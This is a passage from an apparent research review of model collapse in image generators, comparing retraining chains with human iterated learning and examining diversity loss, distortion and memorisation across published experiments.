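The generator matters more when the caption omits something the picture has to show. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) started from thousands of photographs of people. A version of LLaVA described each person's activity or emotion, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew a new picture from the description. The descriptions rarely mentioned age or gender, so the generator had to supply both.

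The people in the new pictures were generally younger and more often looked female. Among photographs of dancing and music, the share of women rose from 23 to 66 per cent, and the share of younger people from 33 to 86 per cent. Among happy faces in one collection, the share of women rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The gender in a dance photograph only weakly predicted the gender in the picture that replaced it, with an agreement of 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

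Sharpened production alone would have enlarged the majority already present in the photographs. Instead, women went from a minority to a majority in dance pictures, and their share in sports pictures rose from 9 to 20 per cent. This looks more like convergence to the generator's prior, which happened almost immediately because the captions contained so little information about gender.

These results come from a single pass through the two models. Dogan and colleagues ran five passes only in small tests, where consecutive descriptions soon became very similar. A LLaVA model labelled the age and gender of the people in the new pictures, so some of the shift could be labelling error. Still, together with the loops of Hintze and colleagues, the experiment suggests that the end point depends on which information is lost at each step as well as on each model's prior.

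### Using a loop to measure a prior

A loop of captions and pictures resembles Gibbs sampling, since it alternates between sampling a picture given a caption and a caption given a picture. Gibbs sampling works only if both samples come from the same joint distribution. Two separately trained models do not normally share one. Hintze and colleagues also used a guidance scale of 7.5 and asked for artistic descriptions. Their loop may well have a stationary distribution, but there is no reason to think it equals the prior of either model.

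Zhu and Griffiths avoided this problem in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* by having the model make only one of the two draws. For example, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, their program picked a random age between 1 and 80 for the next question. Someone who meets a man who will live to 80 is equally likely to meet him at any of those ages, so the program draws the data correctly and only GPT-4's expectations are unknown. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each topic, at a temperature of 1, and treated the final answers as samples from GPT-4's prior.

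GPT-4's answers often resembled those from similar chains of people, though Zhu and Griffiths could compare the two only by eye because the human results were available only as graphs. The most common answers matched for lifespans, film running times and cake baking times. People tend to overestimate the length of pharaohs' reigns, and GPT-4's answers were more accurate.

The results for coin flips are harder to interpret. GPT-4 saw ten flips and predicted how the same coin would land, and its chains moved toward nearly all heads or nearly all tails. Zhu and Griffiths say this matches human behavior, but they compare it with chains of people who learned two words for an object. In Reali and Griffiths' coin task, nine of ten human chains moved toward an even split.

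The best check on a measured prior is whether it can predict other answers. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with questions about whether a protein switches a gene on or off. For proteins that switch it on, predictions from the measured prior correlated with GPT-4's separate judgements at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior. For proteins that switch it off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72. The measured prior seems to reflect something about how GPT-4 judges these questions, but the improvement over a flat prior is modest. The method also assumes that GPT-4 answers like a sampling learner.

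Zhu and Griffiths point out that their procedure cannot cause model collapse, because GPT-4's weights never change. The procedure would be difficult to repeat with an image generator's training, because an experimenter can easily write down the chance of meeting a man at a given age, but the hypotheses of an image generator are distributions over pictures.

### How varied generators are before any retraining

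It is easier to measure how much a generator's pictures vary when it gets the same prompt several times. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) did this in *ACVA-Bench* with six current models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. They chose 150 abstract concepts from Chinese, such as loyalty and freedom, and asked each model for three pictures of each concept. The prompt named only the concept and suggested no objects or scenes.

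GPT-Image-2 expressed the concepts best, and its pictures varied least. About 90 per cent of them passed the test for meaning, compared with 13 per cent for Qwen-Image, whose pictures varied most. GPT-Image-2 kept drawing wedding rings and hearts for marriage and a flying bird for freedom. For 112 of the 150 concepts, its pictures were below the median for variety in both appearance and visual metaphor. Across the six models, the correlation between average quality and average image variety was −0.89.

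Part of that correlation may exist only because there are more ways to get a concept wrong than right. A model's pictures can also look different but express the same idea. NextStep-1.1 produced some of the most visually varied pictures, but in 31 per cent of cases they differed mainly in style and composition and repeated much the same metaphor.

This is the best support here for the idea that a generator's prior is less varied than real images, but it is indirect. "Low" variety means low compared with the other models' pictures, and Wang and colleagues did not include pictures by people. Human illustrators might also draw rings to represent marriage. Three pictures per concept are too few to show what a model produces only rarely. A strong base model could start a retraining chain with little variety, but Yoon and colleagues used the much older Stable Diffusion v1.5, which may behave differently.

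### Predictions for retraining chains

If retraining an image generator works like iterated learning, four things should happen.

1. The end state should not depend on the starting images. Chains with the same base model and captions should end up alike even if one starts with photographs and another with drawings. This is the most useful prediction, because drift and sharpened production both leave traces of where a chain began. It should fail when each generation fine-tunes the previous model, since that chain has no fixed point to return to.

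2. The end state should resemble the prior. When every generation starts from the same base model, the obvious comparison is with that model's own pictures for the captions, which an experimenter can generate before any fine-tuning. If the starting images are less varied than those pictures, recall measured against a varied set of real images should rise.

3. Rare content should disappear first. Drift predicts this too. For language models, Guo and colleagues made the prediction more specific: the loss should follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of frequency, as it does when people regularise language. Their results matched the human curve closely, with an R² of 0.94. For images, a sharper test would use content that is rare in the starting pictures but common in the base model's output. Drift would tend to remove it, while convergence to the prior should make it more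 common.

4. Fewer images per generation should mean faster change. Drift also predicts this, and the training schedule can create or hide the effect. Guo and colleagues went through 50,000 passages three times in batches of 32, which takes about 4,700 training steps. With 5,000 passages, the same schedule would take about 470, so the weights would stay closer to the base model and its influence would grow. If the number of steps stayed at 4,700, that influence would not grow in the one-weight model, and any faster change would have to come from drift or from copying.

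## Diversity loss when image models are trained on their own images

Image generators lose diversity when they train on their own pictures, sometimes within five generations. The cause is harder to establish. Researchers ran these experiments mostly to find out how fast the pictures deteriorate and how much real data prevents it. None set out to test the four predictions from the theory of human chains, but some of their results bear on them.

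### Faces and digits

For faces, Alemohammad and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. The first generation trained on 70,000 photographs, and later ones on 70,000 newly generated faces. For handwritten digits, they used a diffusion model that received each digit's label and trained on 60,000 pictures per generation. Every generation of both models started from random weights.

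Researchers have tested three kinds of training loop. In a synthetic-only loop, each model trained only on images generated by the previous model. In a fixed-data loop, the training set also included the original real images in every generation. In a fresh-data loop, each model trained on synthetic images and real images that no earlier model had seen.

The experiments also used both unbiased and biased sampling. In unbiased runs, the program drew pictures just as the model had learned to, while in biased runs it favoured typical pictures. For digits, the main experiment did this with a guidance scale of 2. For faces, the biased runs used *truncation*, which moved the internal code for each face 30 per cent of the way toward the average code.

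Alemohammad and colleagues plotted FID, precision and recall for each generation but did not tabulate the values. The curves moved in these directions:

| Loop | Sampling | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-only | Unbiased | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Synthetic-only | Biased | Rose | Rose | Fell faster |
| Fixed-data | Unbiased (faces) | Rose more slowly | Fell more slowly | Fell more slowly |
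| Fixed-data | Biased (digits) | Rose | Could rise | Fell |
| Fresh-data | Unbiased (digits) | Levelled off | Not reported | Not reported |

The real photographs in the fixed-data loop slowed the decline even though their share of the training set shrank with each generation. The generated faces accumulated, so by the sixth generation the training set held 350,000 of them alongside the 70,000 photographs.

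Without biased sampling, each model's mistakes went unfiltered into the next training set. The ten clusters of digits drifted away from the real ones and eventually merged. By the tenth generation the digits were illegible, although the model still received the labels. With a guidance scale of only 1.25, the digits stayed legible, but they shrank toward a single version of each numeral and recall fell to zero. Guidance removes unusual pictures, both bad drawings and good drawings in an uncommon style.

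Recall drops when the generated pictures become more alike, or when they stay varied but move away from the real ones. Illegible digits, for example, would have low recall however much they differed from one another. In the unbiased runs, precision fell along with recall, so some of the drop in recall may reflect lower quality rather than less diversity. Precision rose in the biased runs even as recall fell, so those pictures must have covered a smaller part of the real range.

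The best evidence of lost diversity therefore comes from biased sampling, where sharpened production predicts the loss without assuming a prior. Vats and colleagues describe a similar result by Hataya and colleagues, who replaced part of a real training set with generated images. A diffusion model trained on the mixture had higher precision but much lower recall.

Alemohammad and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity in the unbiased runs to random errors from finite samples. Drift from these errors alone would be far too weak to explain it. If a bell curve is refitted each generation to 70,000 of its own draws, its expected variance falls by less than 0.01% in five generations. Neural networks make larger errors, which need not be random. The generated faces developed cross-hatched marks that were absent from the original photographs and grew stronger each generation, possibly because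 of the network's design. This pattern is more like the influence of a prior than like drift, but it concerns what the faces look like, not how varied they are.

### A hundred generations of digits

If a retraining chain converges to a prior, the distribution of its pictures should eventually stop changing. Five or ten generations may be too few to see this. Alemohammad and colleagues ran one chain for 100 generations, using an older type of GAN trained on images of digits, and all three scores kept getting worse.

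Vats and colleagues ran two chains of the same length with diffusion models, one given the digit's label and one given no label. Each generation trained from random weights on 50,000 pictures made by the previous generation, with no real data. A third chain ran for ten generations on ImageNet-5, their subset of ImageNet containing photographs of cats, terriers, insects, monkeys and wading birds. They also ran frozen-model loops, in which an unchanging diffusion model redrew each picture from features that a classifier had extracted from it.

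Two FID scores were used to check whether a chain had settled. One measured the distance between successive generations, and the other measured the distance between each generation and the original pictures. In the chain with labels, both scores levelled off after about 90 generations. The digits remained recognisable but turned into repeated templates. In the chain without labels, the distance from the original digits was still rising almost linearly at generation 100. The ImageNet-5 pictures lost most of their content within five rounds, and their scores barely changed over the last three of the ten rounds.

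Vats and colleagues attribute the difference to how compressible the pictures are. A digit needs far fewer features to be recognisable than a photograph of a monkey does, so it can survive many imperfect copies. This is plausible, but the chains also differed in picture size, network size and training. Based on their settings, each digit model processed about 51 million training examples (counting repeats), and each ImageNet-5 model only 12 million. The photographs may have deteriorated faster partly because their networks were trained on fewer examples for a harder task.

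The researchers call the end state *neural resonance*, after a 1969 piece by the composer Alvin Lucier, who played a recording of his voice into a room and re-recorded it until only the room's own tones remained. In their account it requires two conditions. One is *ergodicity*, which means that the chain approaches a single stationary distribution from any starting point. The other is *directional contraction*, in which the differences between pictures become concentrated in fewer and fewer directions of the feature space. They measure this with the participation ratio:

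PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one of the main directions. If four directions have equal variance, the ratio is 4. If one has 97 per cent of the variance and the other three have 1 per cent each, the ratio is about 1.06.

The ratio fell in all the diffusion chains. Pictures within each class also became more alike in the retrained chains, whereas the spread within classes grew at first in the frozen loops. These are useful measures of lost diversity because, unlike recall, they don't depend on how close the pictures are to real ones. But they don't explain the loss, which Vats and colleagues observed after running the chains and did not derive from any property of the networks. Ergodicity can't explain it either, since a chain can have a single stationary distribution that is more varied than its starting pictures.

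The two sets of digit experiments also gave different results. Alemohammad and colleagues' digits were illegible after ten generations of unbiased sampling, while Vats and colleagues' labelled digits were still recognisable after a hundred. Both teams trained diffusion models with labels from scratch. The difference may be because Vats and colleagues used the same random seeds in every generation. Diffusion models tend to turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture, so each model may have largely reproduced the previous model's images. Differences in training and sampling could also have contributed. If such settings determine whether a chain ends in neat templates or scribbles, its end point is weak evidence about the effect of the network's design alone.

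The idealised chain of Khelifa and colleagues independently predicts an end point that approaches plain noise as the share of fresh real pictures goes to zero. This fits Vats and colleagues' description of the last ImageNet-5 pictures as nearly random noise with faint silhouettes, but not their description elsewhere of the same pictures as simple textures and blobs of colour. When Khelifa and colleagues retrained real networks on small photographs for eight generations, the pictures lost fine detail, although leftover noise should have added some. They attribute this to smoothing by the trained networks, an error that their idealised chain leaves out.

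### Pictures made from captions

In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) retrained an early version of Stable Diffusion on its own pictures for ten generations, using the same 1,000 captions from a collection of everyday photographs each time. They measured diversity as the variance of the pictures in the feature space of CLIP, a network that represents pictures and captions in the same space.

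This variance fell about four times as fast as it did when the model trained on real photographs. The pictures also matched their captions better as they became less varied. Background details that the captions did not mention disappeared, along with fine texture. For example, one caption described a cat sitting on top of a vehicle but specified almost nothing about the surroundings.

The experiment does not fit well with the second prediction, that a chain should end near the base model's own output. The first pictures in this chain came from the base model, so the chain started where the prediction says it should end. If every generation starts again from the base model, the one-weight model of fine-tuning predicts no systematic change. If each generation continues training the previous model, as Hu and colleagues appear to have done, only errors should move the chain. Yet the colours became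 more saturated from the first generation on, and variety fell steadily.

Strong guidance is known to reduce variety and increase saturation, so it may have caused the changes in the retraining chain. Training itself also contributed, since saturation rose even when the model was trained on real photographs. Much damage can occur without a chain. A comparison model trained repeatedly on only the base model's first pictures reached an FID of 242 by generation 10, compared with 253 for the retraining chain. The chain lost more variety and gained more saturation than the comparison model, but both changed in the same direction.

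Hu and colleagues tested ten occupations, with 100 pictures of each, using a classifier to judge whether the person was a man or a woman. This was the closest they came to measuring variety within a single prompt, as they did not report recall or overall variety for repeated pictures of one prompt. After ten generations the share of women had generally risen, even for occupations where most of the pictures already showed women. The pictures for those occupations became less mixed, but where men had been the majority, the same shift could make them more mixed. So a fall in overall variance doesn't imply that every prompt loses every kind of variety.

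Hu and colleagues suspected that the colours caused this shift. When they reduced the saturation after each generation, the proportions for most occupations moved back toward the base model's, so a small technical bias repeated over ten generations had apparently changed which groups appeared in the images. The direction of the shift does not fit a return to the base model, which would have kept the original proportions, or simple sharpening, which would have enlarged whichever group was in the majority.

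Hu and colleagues also retrained a captioning model on its own captions, and the variance rose. By generation 10 it used about 200 more distinct words or word pieces than a captioner trained on human captions, though its grammar had deteriorated. They argue that the variety of a model's output moves toward that of its input. Captions contain less information than pictures, so a generator that draws from captions loses variety, while a captioner gains it. If that is right, the loss in image generators comes partly from the captions and not only from the learner.

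### Which content disappears first

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that performance on rare content deteriorates early in retraining, but testing the third prediction in image generators requires a more detailed record of what disappears and when. The experiments with faces and captions don't provide one. Vats and colleagues document one loss. In their chain without labels, the digit 4 disappeared around generation 87 and had not returned by generation 100.

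Fours made up roughly a tenth of the original collection. With 50,000 pictures per generation, drift would typically change their share by only about 1.3 percentage points over 87 generations. But a small, constant bias could easily remove them. If each model made about 10 per cent fewer fours than its training set contained, 5,000 of them would dwindle to fewer than one in that time.

This is evidence against drift as the main cause, at least for that digit. Guidance is also unlikely to be the cause, because it compares a model's estimates with and without a label, and this model had no labels. The network or the sampling program may have been worse at fours, whose strokes could have blended into other digits. With only one chain, we can't tell whether fours were bound to disappear. If ten such chains all lost their fours first, that would suggest a shared bias, whereas a different first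 loss in each chain would suggest a larger role for chance. Guo and colleagues could compare the order of losses in language models with human data, but these image experiments don't allow a similar comparison.

The fourth prediction, that fewer images per generation should mean faster change, has not been tested in these chains. Alemohammad and colleagues varied the number of draws in their bell-curve simulations, but none of the three teams varied only the number of images each retrained generator produced for the next generation. Comparing the chain with 1,000 captioned pictures to the chains with 50,000 digits doesn't test the prediction, because they also differ in almost every other way.

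### Do different starting images lead to the same end?

The first prediction is that the end state should not depend on the starting images. In Alemohammad and colleagues' fresh-data loop, one chain started with 2,000 real handwritten digits and another with 3,000, and within a few generations both had about the same FID. This is consistent with the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because the starting sets differed only in size. Equal FID scores also don't show that the two chains' images were alike or equally varied.

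These chains also had to converge because each later generation trained on 2,000 generated digits and 2,000 new real ones, and the real digits pull every chain toward the same distribution. In *Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026), the contribution of an error made m generations ago is multiplied by (1 − α)²ᵐ, where α is the share of fresh data. When α is one half, as it is here, about 0.1 per cent of the contribution is left after five generations. The effect of the starting point would therefore fade even if the network had no prior.

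*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) compared chains that started from digits with biased colours to chains that started from an unbiased set. The bias did not grow significantly over the generations. However, the generated digits were added to the original ones, so every generation's training data still included the chain's starting set. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the difference between the chains would have faded if only generated pictures had been passed on.

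Vats and colleagues argue mathematically that diffusion chains converge to the same stationary distribution regardless of where they start. Their detailed proof covers the frozen-model loop. The sampling program adds random noise that can take any value, so any picture has some chance of being followed by any other. Because pixel values are bounded, they argue, this chance cannot fall below some minimum, ε. If so, the chain's distance from the stationary distribution is multiplied by at most 1 − ε at each step.

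Such a guarantee can be too weak to be useful. If ε were one in a billion, it would take about 700 million steps to guarantee that the distance had halved, and for whole pictures ε is probably much smaller. The loops may converge much sooner than this proof guarantees.

Vats and colleagues extend the result to retrained chains without a separate proof, and the extension is doubtful. The model changes in every generation, so the minimum would have to hold for every model the chain could produce. The bell-curve chain shows how this can fail. As long as its variance is above zero, every number has some chance of appearing next, yet the curve still shrinks to a single point that depends on where the chain began. The fixed random seeds are also a problem because they repeat the same noise in every generation. Any fresh randomness would have to come from training, and Vats and colleagues themselves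 classify loops without randomness as non-ergodic.

They also did not test the claim by running retrained chains from different starting images. When both FID scores level off, that chain has stopped changing, but another chain might have settled on different images. In their only direct comparison of starting points, they repeatedly turned horses into zebras and back using a fixed pair of networks, with no retraining. After 200 rounds, the patterns still depended on the starting image and on which animal came first, which is the opposite of the claimed result. This does not contradict their proof, because those networks add no noise.

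*Cyclic image generation using chaotic dynamics* (2024) describes a larger test, in which 980 pictures from one category went through the same unchanging generator 3,000 times. Different starting pictures led to more similar results in this test. The region they covered in the feature map shrank quickly and then kept a fairly stable shape, but the pictures did not settle into a single image or a repeating cycle. The test used only one category, and because the generator was not retrained, the results cannot show what happens when the model itself changes.

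*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies groups of models that train on real data and on one another's output. It gives conditions under which the models return to a fixed point, a state that further retraining leaves unchanged. The theorem assumes that such a point exists and applies only to models that start near it. It does not rule out a second fixed point reached from other starting images.

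For language models, Guo and colleagues ran the kind of test that is missing for images. They fine-tuned the same base model in every generation but started some chains with natural text and others with artificially regular text. They then scored how systematically the form of a sentence reflected its meaning. The chains that started with regular text fell from 0.52 to 0.33 after ten generations, while those that started with natural text peaked at 0.47 and ended at 0.31. The similar end points give the theory some support, but texts with the same score on one measure can differ in most other ways.

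The same design would suit Yoon and colleagues' image chain, because it also returns to one base model. Two runs of the chain, one starting from varied photographs and the other from much less varied drawings, would test the first two predictions together. Using a guidance scale of 1 in both runs would remove the deliberate sharpening.

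## Distorted images and copied training examples

Chains of people tend to end in something familiar, such as a cat or a straight line. Some retraining chains end in pictures nobody can recognise, although every round starts from a generator that makes good ones. In others, the generators copy their training examples instead of making new pictures. Neither outcome looks like a return to what the learner expects.

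### Six rounds from the same base model

Yoon and colleagues ran their chain on four collections: 1,008 Pokémon characters, 1,000 photographs of celebrities, 832 photographs of butterflies and 391 illustrations in a hand-drawn style. In each of six rounds, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 for 100 passes through the pictures, or about 16,800 training steps for the Pokémon.

The first pictures looked good at the usual guidance scale of 7.5. Quality began to fall in the third round, and the pictures were unrecognisable two or three rounds later. Recall fell substantially in every experiment but, as with the illegible digits, this does not show how alike the pictures had become.

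The researchers measured the damage as the average rise in FID per round:

collapse rate = (FID₆ − FID₁) / 5

They varied eleven other settings, including the captions, the learning rate and the number of training passes, but none of these changes prevented collapse. Replacing 90 per cent of each training set with real pictures was among the most effective changes, yet FID still doubled in six rounds. Replacing half of each set hardly helped.

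The guidance scale mattered most. For the Pokémon, three settings gave these results:

| Guidance scale | Pictures | Spread of the values the model decodes into pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Blurred from the start, and eventually without structure | Shrank |
| 2.5 | Deteriorated most slowly | Changed least of the three |
| 7.5 | Saturated colours and repeated patterns, from the third round | Grew longer tails |

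A scale of 2.5 also suited the illustrations, but it badly damaged both sets of photographs, for which 1.5 worked best. Even for the Pokémon, 2.5 only delayed the saturated patterns, which appeared when Yoon and colleagues extended that chain to twelve rounds.

*Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) reports the same instability in a different line of work, an attempt to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 with rewards. When every picture received the same reward, the procedure amounted to training the model on its own output. The pictures became blurry or developed saturated colours and geometric patterns, depending on the guidance scale.

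The experiments also partly test the fourth prediction, that fewer images per generation should mean faster change. Among sets of 100 to 2,000 celebrity photographs, the smaller ones deteriorated sooner, and all were badly damaged by the sixth round. Generating five Pokémon pictures per caption instead of one delayed the damage by about one round.

The result is in the predicted direction, but it does not favour a prior over other explanations. Yoon and colleagues used the same number of training steps for every set of photographs, so the model saw each picture more often when the set was small. If anything, that should weaken the base model's relative influence on the details of each picture. Drift or overfitting to individual pictures fits the result at least as well as a prior does.

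### A model from animal breeding

To explain the damage, Yoon and colleagues used a model that geneticists apply to traits such as height or milk yield. The trait follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance V. Part of the variance, G, is genetic and passes to the offspring. The rest, E, is new random variation in every generation, so V = G + E.

Suppose that only animals from a chosen part of the curve breed, and that their average trait differs from the population's by S. The next generation inherits only the genetic part of that difference. If selection leaves a share c of the variance, and this becomes the next generation's genetic variance, then:

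μ′ = μ + (G/V) × S

V′ = cV + E

The variance settles at E/(1 − c), while the mean keeps moving. If only the top half of the population breeds, for example, c is about 0.36, so the variance settles at about 1.57E and the mean rises by 0.36√E every generation. After ten generations the mean has moved nearly three of the population's standard deviations, although the population is as varied as before.

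For the pictures, the trait is fine detail, measured as the strength of high spatial frequencies. High guidance acts like selection for more detail and low guidance like selection for less. The researchers matched a guidance scale of 7.5 to keeping the top 5 per cent of the curve, 2.5 to keeping about half, and 1.0 to keeping 30 per cent near the bottom. The model's averages stayed close to the measured ones over six rounds.

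This mechanism makes a different prediction from the two main alternatives:

| | Average of the trait | Variance within a set |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Wanders at random | Shrinks toward zero |
| Convergence to a prior | Approaches a fixed value in ever smaller steps | Approaches the level that the prior implies |
| Selection of this kind | Keeps moving in one direction by equal steps | Settles above zero |

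The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yoon and colleagues chose the cut-offs separately for each guidance scale to match curves they already had. They also set the standard deviation of the new variation to 0.25, more than four times the spread they had measured among the original pictures. "Selection" is also an analogy here, since guidance changes each picture as the program makes it and does not discard any.

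Still, the model captures something that drift leaves out. The pictures move in a consistent direction, and that direction depends on the guidance scale.

### Why the base model does not pull the chain back

The results don't match the second prediction, that a chain like this should end near the base model's own pictures for the same captions. Each round starts from a model that makes good pictures and ends with worse pictures than the round before. Stable Diffusion v1.5 can draw a recognisable creature from a Pokémon caption, so a chain that returned to it would still produce pictures of creatures. It might lose the Pokémon style, and that alone would raise its FID.

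A small addition to the one-weight model of fine-tuning shows how this could happen. In that model, each round moves the chain a share r of the way back to the base model. Suppose that generating the pictures also pushes them a fixed distance s in one direction. The chain then settles at this distance from the base model:

s × (1 − r)/r

With r at 0.35, the chain levels off at 1.9 times the push. If training is long enough to reduce r to 0.01, it levels off at 99 times the push, and the first six rounds move it 5.8 times the push in nearly equal steps. Over those six rounds, the chain would look just like one with no pull toward the base model.

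Less training should strengthen the pull, but changing the number of passes or dividing the learning rate by ten did not prevent the damage. Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned a single model continually instead of restarting from the base model each time. Pictures collapsed at guidance scales of 1.0 and 7.5 and held up at 2.5, much as before, so restarting seems to have given little protection.

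FID doubled in the runs with 90 per cent real pictures, which is harder to explain. Suppose each model adds a fixed error to the average error of its training pictures. If a tenth of those pictures come from the previous model, the total error can grow to at most 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, times its first-round value. FID depends roughly on the square of this error, so it should rise by no more than about 23 per cent.

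That limit holds whether the error comes from a prior or from the steady push in the genetic model. A few generated pictures must therefore have had an influence out of proportion to their number, which simple averaging of data and prior would not produce.

### Guidance as the cause

A defender of the theory can reply that guidance above 1 violates the theorem's condition of faithful production. The large effect of the guidance scale supports this reply, and so does the success of ReDiFine, a remedy from Yoon and colleagues that kept Pokémon pictures at a similar quality for twelve rounds. ReDiFine lowers guidance during the later steps of generating each picture and hides a fifth of the captions during fine-tuning.

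Guidance can do this even if it removes little diversity in each round, because the losses build up over the chain. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) found that the loss in a single model has a limit, and that some diversity remains even at high guidance scales.

The effect of guidance can also grow while its scale stays the same. Bhatnagar, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) isolated a single step of this process in *ReGain*. They fine-tuned a model on four to six photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, and generated five pictures with it. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on those pictures.

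Guidance multiplies the difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt. In the second model, this difference was 48 per cent larger on average across 30 subjects, so a nominal scale of 7.5 acted more like 11. The generated training pictures were about as varied as the photographs, so lower diversity does not explain the increase.

When Bhatnagar and colleagues lowered the guidance scale for making the training pictures from 7.5 to 3, their measure of the inflation fell by only about 12 per cent. This suggests that guidance isn't the whole problem, but a scale of 3 is still well above faithful production, and they tested only one subject, a dog.

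The chains at a guidance scale of 1.0 are stronger evidence against this reply, because their pictures blurred without any deliberate sharpening. Some other error must have caused this, perhaps smoothing by the network or the limited number of sampling steps. At moderate scales, guidance may offset this error by adding back some of the detail that the network loses, which would explain why 2.5 worked better than 1.0.

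Whatever the error is, it is not random. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, briefly fine-tuned generators on their own pictures and then moved the weights in the opposite direction:

new weights = original weights − w × (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

Here w is a positive number that sets the size of the step. At best, FID on ImageNet improved from 1.28 to 1.02. Drift alone would be unlikely to produce a direction whose reversal improves results so consistently.

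They argued that the improvement occurs because sampling favours common pictures, so reversing the training restores the rare ones. Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?*, found a gap in the proof. Reversing the effect of sharpened samples helps a bell-curve model that is narrower than the real data but worsens one that is already too wide, so sharpening alone cannot explain the result.

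Goyal and Yadav also distinguish errors in what a model has learned from distortions that the sampling program adds. Reversal can improve the pictures by offsetting the sampler's distortion, even while the model gets worse. Similarly, a very distorted picture in the Pokémon chain at a guidance scale of 7.5 does not show how far the model's learned distribution has moved, because strong guidance can exaggerate a modest change.

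### A prior of the whole procedure

Another reply is that the base model's usual pictures are the wrong comparison, because the chain might converge to the tendencies of the whole procedure repeated in each round, including the training method and sampling program.

A reasonable mathematical argument supports this. If the prior is a bell curve over weights, centred on the base model, a typical draw from it differs slightly from the base model in a very large number of weights. That draw could make poor pictures even though the base model makes good ones. A chain could then converge to its prior and still produce distorted images.

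The damage also looked similar in all four collections, with blur at low guidance and saturated patterns at high guidance. We would expect this if the procedure, rather than the starting pictures, determined the outcome. But Yoon and colleagues did not measure whether chains from different collections were approaching one another, and the captions also differed between collections.

This reply can be made to fit any result. If the prior is defined as whatever the chain ends in, no result could count against the claim that the chain converges to it, just as no failed series of drawings could show that Bartlett's participants did not expect faces. Anyone defending the reply needs to estimate the procedure's tendencies without running the chain, and then predict where the chain will end.

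An end point that depends on the procedure doesn't require a learner, either. Vats and colleagues simulated Lucier's recording piece by filtering a reading of *War and Peace* 50 times through the measured acoustics of each of ten spaces. The acoustics determined the end state that the sound approached. A room passes some frequencies better than others, and repetition exaggerates the difference without involving any hypotheses about speech or weighing of evidence.

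Distorted pictures could arise in the same way. If they do, calling the procedure's tendencies a "prior" would describe the result, but the theorem would not help explain it.

### Thirty generated faces among 900

In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse* (2023, presented at a workshop in 2025), Bohacek and Farid tested how few generated pictures could cause this damage. They retrained Stable Diffusion v2.1 for five rounds, apparently continuing with the same model each time. Each training set had 900 faces, 30 for each of 30 combinations of age, race and gender, and they varied the share of generated faces from none to all.

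When all the faces were real, five rounds caused no visible damage. When one face in 30 (3.3 per cent) was generated, the pictures were highly distorted by the fifth round. The faces also became very similar in the later rounds, especially when more than 10 per cent of the training faces were generated.

The run with only real faces shows that repeated training was not enough to cause the distortion. A prior of the training procedure should also act on real pictures. Real pictures could counteract it, but then 870 of them should do so almost as well as 900.

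Bohacek and Farid ran two further controls. In one, they matched the colours of the generated faces to those of real ones, and in the other, they replaced faces that had obvious flaws. They made these changes in every round, but neither slowed the collapse. The harmful feature must be something other than colour or visible flaws, and could be a texture too faint to notice in a single picture.

The damage also spread beyond faces. After training with 25 per cent generated faces, the model often added the same textures to unrelated scenes, such as a marine biologist diving among sunflowers. In the single round that Bhatnagar and colleagues studied, the inflated guidance spread less widely. After training on one dog, it affected the prompt "a dog" almost fully and "a cat" about half as much, but hardly affected "a chair" or "a beach" until the last sampling steps. The damage in the face experiment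 may have spread further because it used more rounds, more pictures or a different training method.

Five more rounds of training on real faces only partly repaired the model. FID returned to its original level, but some faces still had artefacts. The researchers write that the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, had almost recovered, but they report an average of 27.3 after the repair, compared with 35.1 for the base model.

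The recovery was probably slow because the damaged weights carried over between rounds, so training on real pictures had to undo the earlier training. In the Pokémon chain, only the pictures pass between rounds, so a single round on the original pictures would recreate the first-round model.

### From new pictures to copies

In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a different failure. They trained diffusion models from scratch on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then trained each later model only on the previous one's pictures. They used starting sets of six sizes, from 1,024 to 32,768 photographs.

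The *generalisation score* is the average distance between each generated picture and the most similar training picture. It is high when a model makes new pictures and near zero when it copies. The score fell almost exponentially over the rounds. Models in the largest chain began by making new pictures and ended by reproducing their training pictures, while those in the smallest chain copied from the first round.

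The researchers link the change to a fall in *entropy*, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. They estimated entropy from the distance between each training picture and its nearest neighbour in the same set. Lower entropy went with more copying. Across all the chains, the correlation between entropy and the logarithm of the generalisation score was 0.91.

Part of that correlation arises because both measures depend on distances to the nearest training picture. If the training pictures form tight clusters, a new picture from one of those clusters will lie close to a training picture even if the model did not copy it. Side-by-side comparisons of generated and training pictures give more direct evidence of copying.

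Shi and colleagues also tried to raise entropy by generating twice as many pictures as they needed and keeping a subset that lay far apart. The next models copied less, which supports a causal link between entropy and copying. When they chose from all earlier pictures, including the real ones, FID after eight rounds was 44.7 instead of 75.7. This result is harder to interpret because the method also tends to choose real pictures. In a similar experiment with faces, it raised their share from 12.5 to 65 per cent.

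The total variance of the pictures barely fell, even as the distance between neighbouring pictures collapsed. The pictures formed many small clusters spread across roughly the same overall range as before. A measure based on variance would have missed most of this loss.

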